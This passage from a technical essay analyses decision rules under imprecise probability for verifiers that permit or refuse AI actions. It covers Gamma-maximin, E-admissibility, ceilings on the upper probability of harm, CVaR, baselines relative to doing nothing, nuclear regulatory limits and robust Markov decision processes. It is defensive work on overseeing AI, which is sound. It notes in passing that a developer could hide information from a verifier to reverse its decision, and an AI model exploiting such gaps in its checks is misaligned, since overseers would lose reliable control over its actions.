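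That answer fails if the person can randomise. Choosing option 2 with probability 20% and option 3 with probability 80% gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. This beats option 5 under every member of the set, so maximality now rules out option 5, and Gamma-maximin selects the mixture instead. Troffaes shows that maximality and E-admissibility agree if every such mixture is available. That result requires a closed credal set, one that includes its boundary. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that if the set is not closed, comparing options in pairs can fail to identify the ones that are best under some member, even when mixtures are available.

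The rules also respond differently to new information. With no information about the coin, maximality keeps all six options. Learning that p is between 0.28 and 0.70 reduces them to four. Shrinking the credal set can remove options from the list that maximality, E-admissibility or interval dominance keeps, but it can't add any. Gamma-maximin usually gives a single answer however little is known. Here it selects option 5 under complete ignorance and switches to option 3 once the lower probability of heads is above 0.35.

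### Permission for one action

Suppose an AI system proposes an action that brings a gain of 1, and a loss of 100 if harm occurs. The probability of harm, p, is between 0.001 and 0.02, and refusing the action is worth 0. The expected value of acting is 1 − 100p, which ranges from −1 to 0.9.

Gamma-maximin refuses, because −1 is less than 0. For any gain g and loss L,

lowest expected value of acting = g − L · upper(H)

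This is at least 0 exactly when upper(H) ≤ g/L, which is 1% in the example. A verifier that permits an action whenever its upper probability of harm is within some ceiling is therefore applying Gamma-maximin to a choice between acting and refusing, with the ceiling as its value for g/L. (The next section asks how to choose the ceiling.)

Under E-admissibility, acting is allowed if it is at least as good as refusing for some member of the set. This requires only that

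lower(H) ≤ g/L

The lower probability of 0.001 easily meets this condition. Refusing is also allowed, because refusing is better if p is 0.02. With only two options, maximality gives the same answer as E-admissibility. So does interval dominance here, because refusing has a fixed value.

The difference is greatest when the agency knows nothing about p. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, Gamma-maximin rules out the action and E-admissibility allows it. An agency that permits every E-admissible action therefore becomes more permissive as its credal set widens, which is the opposite of what most people would want from a safety check. To prevent this, it can permit the action only if refusing is not E-admissible. This restores the limit on the upper probability, which must now be strictly below g/L.

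### A supervised version of the action

Now suppose the AI could also act under human supervision. The supervisor would prevent nine out of ten harms but halve the gain by slowing the work down. The expected value is then 0.5 − 10p.

| Option | Expected value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act freely | 1 − 100p | −1 | 0.9 |
| Act under supervision | 0.5 − 10p | 0.3 | 0.49 |

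Supervised action is better than refusal under every member of the credal set, so all four rules now reject refusal. Acting freely is better than supervised action if p is below 1/180 (about 0.0056) and worse if p is above it. The credal set contains values on both sides, so maximality and E-admissibility reject neither option.

Gamma-maximin selects supervised action, because 0.3 is more than −1. It would let the AI act freely only if the upper probability of harm were at most 1/180, so the option of supervision lowers the effective ceiling from 1% to about 0.56%. If the upper probability were 0.8%, a verifier with a fixed ceiling of 1% would let the AI act freely, with a guaranteed expected value of 0.2, even though supervision would guarantee 0.42.

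Maximality and E-admissibility leave the choice open because the probability functions in the set rank the options differently and neither rule gives any function priority. This differs from a tie, which any small advantage would break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two incomparable options can remain incomparable after one improves slightly. For example, if supervision became cheaper and its value rose to 0.6 − 10p, acting freely would still be better for p below about 0.0044, so both rules would still permit both options.

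Jon Williamson, who prefers a single probability to a set, objects that incomparable options lead to paralysis. The encyclopedia's reply is that one purpose of credal sets is to represent this indecision. That works for a theory of belief, but a verifier has to give an answer. If it permits every option that the decision rule doesn't eliminate, the AI makes the decision and might always choose to act freely.

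The agency could set a default, such as using the most closely supervised of the E-admissible options. Levi instead proposed a second stage that chooses the most secure of them. If an option's security is its lowest expected payoff over the credal set, the second stage selects supervised action, and in the coin example it selects option 3. When the only options are acting and refusing, it selects refusal unless the upper probability is at most g/L, just as Gamma-maximin does. So Levi's two-stage rule can differ from Gamma-maximin only when there are at least three options.

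Security can also be measured by the worst possible outcome, however improbable. Acting freely could end with 1 − 100 = −99, and supervised action could end with 0.5 − 100 = −99.5 if the supervisor missed the harm. By this measure, acting freely is more secure, even though it makes harm ten times as likely. An agency that adopts Levi's test therefore has to say which measure of security it uses, and for rare harms the lowest expected payoff is the more sensible measure.

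### Paying to avoid free information

Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, compared Gamma-maximin with E-admissibility in 2004 and argued that Gamma-maximin goes wrong when people make decisions in sequence. For example, it can require them to pay to avoid free information, the drawback Elga mentioned after conceding that the rule escapes his argument about two bets.

*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) gives an example with two urns, X and Y, that hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble will be drawn from, and a bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

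Before anyone knows which urn the coin toss selected, the probability of black is exactly 1/2, because any extra black marbles in one urn are missing from the other. The bet's expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so a Gamma-maximiser takes it. If they learn that the urn is X, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1 and the expected value anything from −1 to 3, so they refuse the bet. They would also refuse it if they learned that the urn is Y.

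Someone who foresees this will see that they get 0 if they learn which urn it is and 1 − δ if they pay a fee δ to stay ignorant, so they should pay any fee below 1. Statisticians call it dilation when a probability becomes less precise whatever the person learns.

This could not happen to someone with exact probabilities. I.J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a precise Bayesian's decision. Suppose someone knows that urn X holds eight black marbles and urn Y two. If they learn the urn before deciding, they take the bet for X, where it is worth 2.2, and refuse it for Y, where it is worth −0.2. Their expected value is then 0.5 × 2.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.1, compared with 1 without learning the urn. Good's result holds because choosing the best option separately in each case gives an average at least as high as choosing one option for all cases.

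A verifier with a ceiling can reverse its decision in the same way. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two hospitals will use a system once. The agency knows only that the hospitals' probabilities of harm average 0.6%, so each could be anything from 0 to 1.2%. If the ceiling is 1%, the agency permits the use before it learns the result of the toss, because the overall probability of harm is 0.6%. It refuses the use afterwards, because the upper probability is 1.2% for either hospital. The developer then has a reason to keep the result of the toss from the agency.

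### Replies to the information argument

Bradley and Steele regard paying to avoid free evidence as irrational, so they recommend a more permissive rule. Under maximality, somebody who learns which urn it is may either take the bet or refuse it, so they cannot predict their own choice. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence. By Good's theorem, learning has at least as high an expected value as not learning under each probability function in the credal set, provided the later choices maximize expected value under that function. Maximality allows those choices, so not learning can never be clearly better.

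Maximality still allows people to pay to avoid free evidence. Under the member of the set in which all the black marbles are in urn X, learning which urn it is has a value of −0.5 if the person then bets only when it is Y. Bradley and Steele rule out an option only if, under every member, its best possible value is below the other's worst. They would therefore allow a fee of 1.4 to avoid learning, even though the bet is worth only 1. They argue that no other rule does better on free evidence, but an agency would probably want more protection.

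Another reply questions whether free information is always worth having. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that Good's principle may be false. They argue that the right advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking before acting is rational only when it achieves this. In the urn example, a Gamma-maximiser would refuse the bet whichever urn it was, so looking would not make their act depend on the answer. This may excuse them for not looking, but it hardly justifies paying 0.99 to avoid looking.

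Hill (2018), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that critics assume the person sees the same sequence of decisions as the theorist does. This requires the person's initial credal set to have a particular form. If it does not, they must think they face a different sequence. If the contents of the two urns could vary independently, for example, the bet might be worth −1 even before the person learned anything, so they would refuse it from the start and pay nothing to stay ignorant. But this removes the conflict by discarding the known fact that there are exactly ten black marbles in total.

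A verifier's best reply is to choose a whole plan at the start. The plan "learn which urn it is and bet either way" is worth exactly 1 under every member of the set, so a Gamma-maximiser who can commit to it has no reason to pay to avoid learning which urn it is. People may not trust themselves to keep to such a plan, but engineers can build it into a procedure. A later section describes infra-Bayesian planning, which is designed to avoid such reversals. But in the hospital example, committing to a plan would require the agency to permit the use even after learning which hospital it was, when the upper probability of harm for that hospital's patient was 1.2%. The patient might reasonably consider the average over both hospitals irrelevant.

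### Gamma-maximin for the worst losses

Gamma-maximin guards against the worst distribution, but it still averages the good and bad outcomes within each distribution. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, argue that it can therefore accept a severe risk that looks favourable on average. They apply the rule only to losses above a threshold v, choosing the action a that minimises

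the highest value, over all q in the credal set, of E_q[max(cost of a − v, 0)]

The threshold is chosen using data that the learner did not train on, to minimise the average loss in the worst share τ of cases. This average is known as conditional value-at-risk. In one simulation, a doctor can send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care.

| Patient | Send home | Treat for flu | Intensive care |
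|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Flu | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 20 | 14 | 2 |

Take a patient who is either healthy or septic, with a probability of sepsis between 0 and 0.2. Sending a septic patient home has a loss of 20, so the expected loss from sending this patient home is at most 0.2 × 20 = 4. Intensive care could have a loss of 8, so ordinary Gamma-maximin recommends sending the patient home. The modified rule counts only the part of a loss above the threshold v. If v is 8, sending a septic patient home exceeds it by 12, so the worst expected excess is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4. Intensive care never exceeds the threshold, so the modified rule recommends admitting the patient.

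Löhr and colleagues build the credal set by comparing each new case with similar cases in the training data. The set contains every distribution that makes those similar cases at least α times as probable as the best-fitting distribution does. This is a local version of the likelihood ambiguity set described earlier. If there are few similar cases, many distributions meet this condition and the set is wide.

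In the simulation, some septic patients had unusual symptoms, and the training data included only about six such patients. A standard predictor that minimised expected loss had an average loss of 1.63 per patient and a tail loss (the average over the worst cases) of 10.2. With the credal method, the average loss rose to 1.97 and the tail loss fell to 6.7. Admitting everyone to intensive care would have produced an average loss of about 5.8 and a tail loss of 8. The same decision rule also reduced the tail loss when used with a single estimated distribution or with credal sets from a rival method, but it roughly tripled the average loss because it sent nearly every patient to intensive care.

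The advantage depended on data being scarce. With 30 of the unusual septic patients in the training data, the standard predictor's tail cost fell to 7.4, and the rival credal sets did slightly better than the new ones (6.36 versus 6.49).

Löhr and colleagues also tested the method on medical images corrupted to varying degrees. On tissue images, its tail loss was no higher than that of the other methods at any level of corruption. Its average loss was slightly higher than theirs on mildly corrupted images and lower on badly corrupted ones.

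These results don't show that the sets contain the true distribution. In the triage simulation, α was 0.95, so a set included only distributions that fit the nearby cases almost as well as the best one. Under the usual large-sample approximation, such a set for one unknown probability contains the true value only about 25% of the time. Löhr and colleagues leave formal guarantees open, and note that the method relies on the neural network to judge which cases are similar.

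For a driving task, they used a much wider set, with α = 0.15, which corresponds to a confidence level of about 95%. A simulated car could take a short route through three hazardous squares, each with a 10% chance of a crash, or a long detour. The short route had a 27% chance of a crash but a higher expected reward, 20.4 compared with 14. The planner had to choose a route using a fixed dataset with 1 to 50 observations of each hazardous square.

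A planner that maximised expected reward took the short route and crashed on about 27% of its drives. A planner that minimised tail losses using a single estimate also took the short route when its data contained no crashes, because it estimated the danger as zero. The credal planner never crashed. After eight observations of a square without a crash, its upper probability of a crash there was still 21%, and after 20 it was 9%. With enough observations to reveal the danger, the single-estimate planner avoided the short route too, so the credal set improved on it only while data were scarce.

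On a larger map, the direct route had a 13.5% chance of a crash. The tail-averse planner with a single estimate needed 167 observations of each hazardous square before it reliably took the detour, whereas the credal planner took the detour from the first observation.

The credal planner also needed good evidence that the detour was safe. On the smaller map, each ordinary square had 1,000 observations without a crash, which put its upper probability of a crash at about 0.19%. Over the 25 squares of the detour, the upper probability of a crash was about 4.6%. That was low enough for the planner to prefer the detour, but a verifier with a ceiling of 1% would have refused both routes.

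## Setting a ceiling on the upper probability

Most proposals for bounding the harm from an AI system, including the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues tested on the exploding bandit, permit an action only if its upper probability of harm is at most some ceiling, τ. In symbols,

p(H | action) ≤ τ, for every p in the credal set

Engineers call this rule a distributionally robust chance constraint. A chance constraint limits the probability that something goes wrong, and it is distributionally robust if the limit must hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set.

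Planning can be far harder than verification, because a planner has to search all the possible actions for the best one that stays within the ceiling, while a verifier only has to check one proposed action.

### Finding the best permitted action

Take the delivery robot whose stopping point has a known mean and variance but an unknown shape. Its upper probability of reaching the kerb was 1/(1 + k²), where k is its average margin in standard deviations. This is at most τ exactly when

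k ≥ √((1 − τ)/τ)

With a ceiling of 1%, the margin has to be at least √99 (about 9.95) standard deviations. This condition involves only an average and a standard deviation. If the stopping point is linear in the planner's choices, the choices that meet it form a convex set, and standard software can quickly find the one that minimizes the planner's objective.

The problem can be harder when the planner knows the distribution exactly. Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem (2011) point out in *Distributionally robust joint chance constraints with second-order moment information* that the permitted choices may then form a nonconvex or even disconnected set. Even computing the probability for a weighted sum of uniform variables is NP-hard, so no known method handles every large case efficiently. They credit Calafiore and El Ghaoui with finding exceptions, the "radial" distributions, which include the normal.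 For these, a ceiling of up to 50% again reduces to a simple condition on the mean and standard deviation.

For more complicated harms, Zymler and colleagues search for a quadratic function of the uncertain quantities that is never negative and is at least 1 wherever harm occurs. The average of such a function is an upper bound on the probability of harm. This average depends only on the means, variances and covariances, so it is the same for every distribution in the set. The proof of Cantelli's inequality used one such function. A semidefinite program, which is a type of convex program, can find the one that gives the lowest bound.

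When several limits apply at once, the usual method can require larger margins than necessary. Suppose a robot must stay within ten limits, with a 1% ceiling on the upper probability of breaking at least one. The usual method gives each limit a tenth of that ceiling, or 0.1%, so each margin has to be √999, or about 31.6, standard deviations. But if the robot always breaks either all ten limits or none, margins of 9.95 standard deviations are enough.

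### Conditional value-at-risk as a substitute

Planners often replace the ceiling with a limit on conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst share τ of cases. Let L be the amount by which a run exceeds a limit, with negative values for runs that stay inside it. Then

CVaR(L) = the minimum over β of β + E[max(L − β, 0)]/τ

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share τ of runs. If the CVaR of the loss minus the limit is at most 0 under every distribution in the set, the action keeps the upper probability of exceeding the limit to at most τ. If the action broke this ceiling, more than a share τ of runs would exceed the limit under some distribution. The worst share τ would then consist entirely of violations, so its average would be positive. The CVaR condition is easier to handle than the ceiling itself because CVaR is a convex function of the loss.

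Zymler and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent when the set contains all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and the loss is either concave or quadratic in the uncertain quantities. In the robot example, the conditions are equivalent because, in the worst distribution, the robot stops exactly at the kerb with probability τ and well short of it otherwise. The worst cases all have the same loss, so their average equals that loss.

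They also give an example where the substitute is too cautious. An uncertain quantity ξ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harm occurs if ξ is above 1. The loss is ξ − 1 when ξ is at most 1 and 4(ξ − 1) when it is higher. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability of harm is at most 1/2, so the action passes a ceiling of 50%. But the set includes a distribution in which ξ is −2 with probability 1/8, 0 with probability 3/4 and 2 with probability 1/8. The worst half of its probability consists of 1/8 with a loss of 4 and 3/8 with a loss of −1, so the average loss in that half is 0.25. The CVaR condition therefore rejects the action, although the probability of harm under this distribution is only 1/8.

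The CVaR condition rejects the action because of the size of the violation, which a ceiling on probability ignores. An agency that cares how fast a robot is moving when it hits someone might therefore prefer the CVaR condition. It should then choose the loss scale carefully, because changing the loss from 4 to 1 would make the action pass.

For Wasserstein balls, finding the best permitted action is NP-hard in general. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026), on control systems, for example, uses CVaR to get around similar difficulties. In *On Sequential Convex Approximations of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs*, Wang, Jiang and Shen (2026) show how much worse the chosen action can be when CVaR is used. Their example is like ordering from three equally expensive suppliers when at least one unit has to arrive.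 In three of five equally likely scenarios, only one supplier delivers, a different one each time. In the other two, all three deliver. The ceiling on the probability of failure is 50%, and the ball has a radius of 0.01.

The cheapest plan orders 10/9 of a unit from the first supplier and nothing from the others. It fails in two scenarios with a combined probability of 40%, and the extra ninth of a unit ensures that no distribution in the ball can raise the failure probability by more than another 10 percentage points. The CVaR plan costs about 3.4, roughly three times as much, because the CVaR condition counts the full shortfall in the scenarios that fail. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) attributes the same error to fictitious savings in transport costs, which the CVaR condition gives the worst-case distribution for data points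 already in the unsafe region.

Wang and colleagues write the exact constraint as the CVaR constraint minus a term for the size of the violations. They replace that term with a linear approximation around the current plan, solve the resulting convex problem, and repeat. Every plan this produces satisfies the ceiling, and the cost never rises from one plan to the next, though the method may stop before it reaches the best plan. On portfolio problems with several limits, the method lowered the average cost by up to 40% compared with CVaR. In a few seconds, it did at least as well as an exact solver given an hour.

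In Wang and colleagues' setting, the difference between the CVaR condition and the ceiling disappears if none of the recorded cases would have ended in harm under the proposed action, because there are no violations to measure. A verifier that uses the CVaR condition for a harm nobody has yet observed is therefore no more cautious than one that uses the ceiling.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

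A fixed ceiling does not depend on an action's benefits. The previous section showed that a ceiling amounts to a fixed ratio of gain to loss, so a ceiling that suits a cancer treatment is too high for an advertisement. There are also reasons to prefer a fixed ceiling. A developer cannot get it raised by promising enormous benefits, and the people who would be harmed are often not the ones who would benefit.

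A ceiling that ignores the harm of doing nothing is harder to defend. Suppose a power grid has an unknown probability b, between 0 and 0.05, of a major blackout this winter. Letting an AI schedule the maintenance would save money but add 0.001 to that probability, whatever b is.

| | Lowest probability of a blackout | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.05 |
| Let the AI schedule maintenance | 0.001 | 0.051 |
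| Added by the AI | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With a ceiling of 0.01, the verifier refuses because the upper probability of harm if the AI acts is 0.051. Yet refusing leaves an upper probability of 0.05, which is also above the ceiling. The verifier would refuse even an AI that halved the hazard, since the upper probability would still be 0.025.

The remedy is to put the ceiling on the added harm:

the highest value, over all p in the credal set, of p(H | action) − p(H | nothing)

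In the example this is 0.001, so the AI passes. Both terms have to use the same p. Subtracting one upper probability from the other also gives 0.001 here, but it can hide a danger. If one model gives a blackout a probability of 0.05 with the AI and 0 without it, and another model reverses these values, both upper probabilities are 0.05 and their difference is 0. Under the first model, however, the AI raises the probability of a blackout by 0.05.

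The specifications in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme are also relative to doing nothing, but the comparison need not be a difference in probabilities. A ceiling on that difference allows an AI to injure some people if it saves at least as many others. Dalrymple's original specification counts everyone the AI injures who would otherwise have been fine, however many others it saves. Suppose an AI prevents accidents that would have injured 5% of people and causes new ones that injure a different 1%. The difference is −4 percentage points, while Dalrymple's measure is 1%. With a ceiling of 0.5%, the AI would fail his specification even though it would leave far fewer people injured. Ammann's newer wording, an upper bound "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", would fit either measure.

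Dalrymple's measure also requires more of the world model, which has to specify which accidents would have happened without the AI. If 5% of people would be injured without the AI and 5.1% with it, the Fréchet bounds allow the share injured only because of the AI to be anywhere from 0.1% to 5.1%. Even a perfect randomised trial would leave this range, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the AI.

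Either measure can let a serious danger through. If the blackout hazard were 60%, an AI that added 0.001 would still pass. The baseline can also deteriorate. After years of relying on the AI, the grid's operators may have lost the skill to run it themselves, so that switching the AI off would be dangerous and almost anything it did would compare well. An agency could instead compare the AI with a world in which nobody had ever installed it, but that world becomes harder to model every year. (Many small additions can also accumulate, which the next section takes up.)

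*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by a threshold α or more. If α corresponds to a doubling of the odds, a background risk of one in a million may rise to almost two in a million, and one of 5% to about 9.5%. The rule therefore permits a much larger absolute increase in risk when the background risk is 5% than when it is one in a million.

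It would also change which distribution is the worst. The maintenance AI raises the odds of a blackout by only about 2% if b is 0.05, but about a thousandfold if b is one in a million. A verifier that applied this rule to a credal set would therefore refuse because of the most optimistic model of the grid. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by using a single posterior probability. They also assume that withholding an answer is the conservative choice, and say that the threshold needs separate analysis where withholding carries its own risks.

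### Core damage in nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators have long compared uncertain risks with numerical limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, its guide for operators who want to change a plant's licensing basis, uses both the total frequency and the increase the change would cause.

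| Increase per reactor year | The NRC's approach |
|---|---|
| Below 10^-6 | Considers the change without requiring a calculation of the total |
| 10^-6 to 10^-5 | Considers the change only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 10^-4 |
| Above 10^-5 | Does not normally consider the change |

The corresponding limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times lower. Considering both the total risk and the increase avoids the main fault of using either alone. A plant with a high background risk can still make a change that adds almost no risk, but larger increases are allowed only if the total is low. If the total may be well above 10^-4, operators should, under the guide, look for ways to lower it, even when the increase is tiny.

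The NRC compares the *mean* frequency with these limits. Suppose analysts describe their uncertainty about a plant with a lognormal distribution whose median is 2 × 10^-5 per year and whose 95th percentile is ten times higher. The mean is about 5.3 × 10^-5, which is within the limit of 10^-4 for the total. The 95th percentile is 2 × 10^-4, twice the limit, so a regulator that used it would reach the opposite conclusion. The mean can also be the stricter measure. If the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution is more than about 224 times the median, the mean exceeds the 95th percentile because a few very high values dominate the mean.

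This makes the NRC's first comparison a form of averaging. For earthquakes, analysts may weight rival models by their degrees of belief in them. But according to the guide, mean values cannot adequately account for all uncertainty about the models. The operator must also identify alternative assumptions that would bring the result closer to being unacceptable, and either test them or explain why they do not apply. This resembles taking the worst case over a short list of assumptions, each of which must be broadly accepted by experts and have a technical basis at least as sound as that of the assumption it would replace.

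In the three-model example, averaging with equal weights would permit the action, but the operator would still have to address the pessimistic model if experts broadly accepted it. Requiring broad acceptance suits a mature industry, but for a new kind of AI system, experts may not broadly accept any model, including the one behind the main estimate.

The calculation omits some risks. The NRC gives the example of how an organisation's performance affects safety, which analysts cannot yet assess explicitly. The guide suggests stricter limits as one way to allow for omissions, and separately requires several layers of defence, whatever the calculated frequency. It also describes the boundaries between its categories as deliberately blurry. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC has added an optional, more flexible licensing route called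 Part 53, but the older routes remain.

### Numbers for AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This threshold applies to computation and does not set a ceiling on the probability of harm, because a model on either side of it could have any probability of causing harm.

The technical proposals give the form of a ceiling but leave others to choose its value. Dalrymple wrote the limit only as "p%". Ammann's thesis treats acceptable risk as a subject for research on how affected groups can deliberate and how to combine their preferences. Bengio and colleagues say that the limit on residual risk is a value judgement people should make, and they give no figure.

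A ceiling has to specify what it covers. The NRC's limits apply to one reactor for one year. Bengio and colleagues use two thresholds, one for each answer the system releases and one for its whole deployment, because a system could keep every answer within the first threshold and still exceed the second.

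## Whether the worst case may change at every step

A ceiling on the probability of harm from each action does not by itself limit the total probability of harm from many actions. If an AI takes 10,000 actions and each has an upper probability of harm of 10^-5, the probability of at least one harm can be as high as the sum of these upper probabilities, 0.1. If the 10^-5 bound holds for each action whatever happened before it, the probability is at most about 0.095, because the chance that none of the 10,000 actions causes harm is at least (1 − 10^-5)^10,000. To keep the total probability within 1%, an agency would have to lower the ceiling for each action to about 10^-6.

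This sum also requires a bound for each action, and one action can make the next more dangerous. A robot that speeds up may do no harm at that moment but be unable to stop later. A verifier therefore needs a model of how each step leads to the next.

### Models with uncertain transitions

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state for every state and action. That distribution does not depend on how the system reached the current state. In an interval Markov decision process, each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit. A robust Markov decision process allows any set of distributions, so the world model in the guaranteed-safe AI proposal is one. J.K. Satia and R.L. Lave studied the worst case for such models in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*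 (1973).

As Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, researchers usually describe the worst case as a game against an opponent called nature, who picks the distributions. Let V(s) be the upper probability of ever reaching a harmful state from state s when the AI follows a given policy. V is 1 in harmful states and 0 in states from which harm is impossible. In every other state, it satisfies the robust Bellman equation

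V(s) = the maximum, over p in M(s), of Σ p(s′) · V(s′)

Here M(s) is the set of distributions for the action that the policy takes in s, and the sum covers all possible next states s′. A planner that is still choosing its actions would also minimise over them. To solve the equation, the verifier starts with V at 0 everywhere except in the harmful states, then recalculates every state again and again until the values settle. (Stopping too soon gives a number that is too low, a problem for the next section.)

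When each transition probability is known only to lie within an interval, the verifier can find the maximum probability of harm by sorting the possible next states from most to least dangerous. It gives every state its lowest permitted probability, then assigns the remaining probability in that order, raising each state to its upper limit before moving to the next. For example, if a delivery robot may collide with someone, skid or complete its delivery, and a skid leads to a collision with probability at most 0.2, the verifier assigns the remaining probability first to the collision, then to the skid and then to the completed delivery.

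| Next state | V | Permitted probability | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Skid | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Delivery complete | 0 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.85 |

The lower limits add up to 0.901, which leaves 0.099 to assign. We give 0.009 of this to collision, which brings it to its upper limit, and the other 0.09 to the skid. The upper probability of harm is 0.01 × 1 + 0.14 × 0.2 = 0.038. No other assignment gives more, because moving probability to a less dangerous state lowers the sum.

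### One unknown probability or a new one each time

Suppose a repairer opens a machine if the power is out at step one, and gets hurt if the power is back at step two. The agency knows only that the probability of an outage at each step, p, is between 0.1 and 0.9. If p can change between steps, the worst case is 0.9 at step one and 0.1 at step two, so the upper probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If p is the same at both steps and the steps are otherwise independent, the probability of harm is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

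The robust Bellman equation gives 0.81, because it finds the worst distribution for each state separately. This is correct only if the credal set is rectangular, meaning that the distribution in one state never restricts the distribution in another. With each probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the possible pairs fill a square if p can differ between the two states, but only the square's diagonal if p must be the same in both.

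The two assumptions give the same answer when the same choice is worst at every step. If either outage were enough to cause harm, nature would choose 0.9 both times, and the upper probability would be 0.99 whether or not p was fixed. Likewise, a constant hazard of 10^-5 produces the 0.095 for 10,000 actions. The assumptions give different answers when a high probability is dangerous at one step and a low one at another. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two states in which the difference never disappears. Nature can make the system switch states at every step if it can change its choice, but with a fixed choice the system switches at most half the time on average after the first step.

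Suilen and colleagues report that letting nature change its choice when the system returns to the same state makes no difference to long-run rewards if nature's choices for different states and actions are independent. They report a similar result for the probability of reaching a state in interval models without actions. However, it can matter whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing. In one of their examples, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 75 if nature must choose without seeing the action, but only 55 if nature sees it first. An attacker who watches what an AI does before responding is like nature in the second case.

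### Why a fixed unknown is hard to compute

In *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), Iyengar proved that the main results for ordinary Markov decision processes carry over to rectangular sets. The verifier can work backwards from the harmful states, because the worst choice in each state depends only on how dangerous the next states are. Without rectangularity, the choice in one state can restrict the choices in others. Suilen and colleagues credit Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem with showing that computing the worst case for a given policy is then NP-hard, even if the set is convex.

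Grand-Clément proves this by adapting an argument by Joel Goh and coauthors. A system moves between n places along one-way roads, with fixed transition probabilities. The probabilities of moving into each place must add up to 1, as must those of moving out of it. The worst case is the set of probabilities that makes the system return to its starting place as rarely as possible. The average time to return cannot exceed n steps, and the worst possible outcome is that every return takes exactly n. This can happen only if some route visits every place once before returning. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, so a fast method for finding the worst case would also solve that problem quickly.

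The worst case is manageable to compute when little is unknown. In the repairer example, the verifier can try many values of p and keep the highest answer, with an allowance for the values it didn't try. It can also run an ordinary calculation for each of the three world models in the first section. But if 20 numbers are unknown and it tries every combination of nine values for each, it has to run about 10^19 calculations. Planning is harder still. According to Grand-Clément, finding the policy with the best worst case is NP-hard in general, even with only two possible models.

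### Which assumption suits the evidence

Letting the worst case change at every step is reasonable when conditions can change, as with an attacker who switches tactics. It is also the cautious choice, because the worst case may still stay the same throughout, so the upper probability is never below the one for a fixed unknown. But for many hazards, one cause affects several steps. A patient's genes may affect every stage of a disease, for example, yet a rectangular set allows them to be favourable at one stage and unfavourable at the next.

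Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, see a statistical advantage in treating the unknown transition probabilities as fixed, because a good confidence set is much easier to build for a process that does not change. But they think the resulting problem is hard to solve, so they build the set as if the probabilities were fixed, then let the worst case change within it at every step. They use likelihood sets because intervals can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly, and they find that the robust calculation takes hardly more computation than the ordinary one.

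The compromise can greatly raise the bound. Suppose a task passes once through each of 100 states, and engineers have tested each state 10,000 times without harm. A 95% confidence set can contain every combination of fixed harm rates that gives this clean record a probability of at least 5%. In each combination, the 100 rates add up to at most about 0.0003, so the upper probability of harm during the task is about 0.03%. The robust Bellman equation cannot use a limit on the total. Nilim and El Ghaoui's method replaces it with a limit for each state, which is also about 0.0003, since the other 99 rates might all be 0. All 100 rates can then be 0.0003 at once, which raises the upper probability to about 3%.

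If the harm rates change over time, even the 3% is unjustified, because the rates during testing may not apply later. An agency that wants to allow for change has to specify how far the rates could move, which it cannot determine from the test record alone.

The choice also determines whether an AI can benefit from experience. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which succeeds while the other fails. If nature fixes which is which at the start, the agent can choose at random once and then succeed every time. If nature can swap them before each choice, the agent can never guarantee more than a 50% chance of success, and its past results are useless. For the same reason, a verifier that lets nature choose freely at every step can't use a record without harm to lower its bound as a deployment goes on.

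Verification researchers now often learn interval models from data. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) recommends them for systems whose exact transition probabilities are hard to obtain but can be bounded from data. A harm that has never occurred usually has an interval that starts at 0, so whether it is possible at all depends on nature's choice of probability. According to *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), such intervals turn verification into something like a game when the specification concerns a sequence of events, such as "every alarm is eventually followed by a shutdown". The verifier then needs an automaton (the device that tracks whether the system is obeying the specification) that never has to guess what will happen next. The paper also derives probabilistic guarantees for intervals learned from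 samples.

### Infra-Bayesian planning

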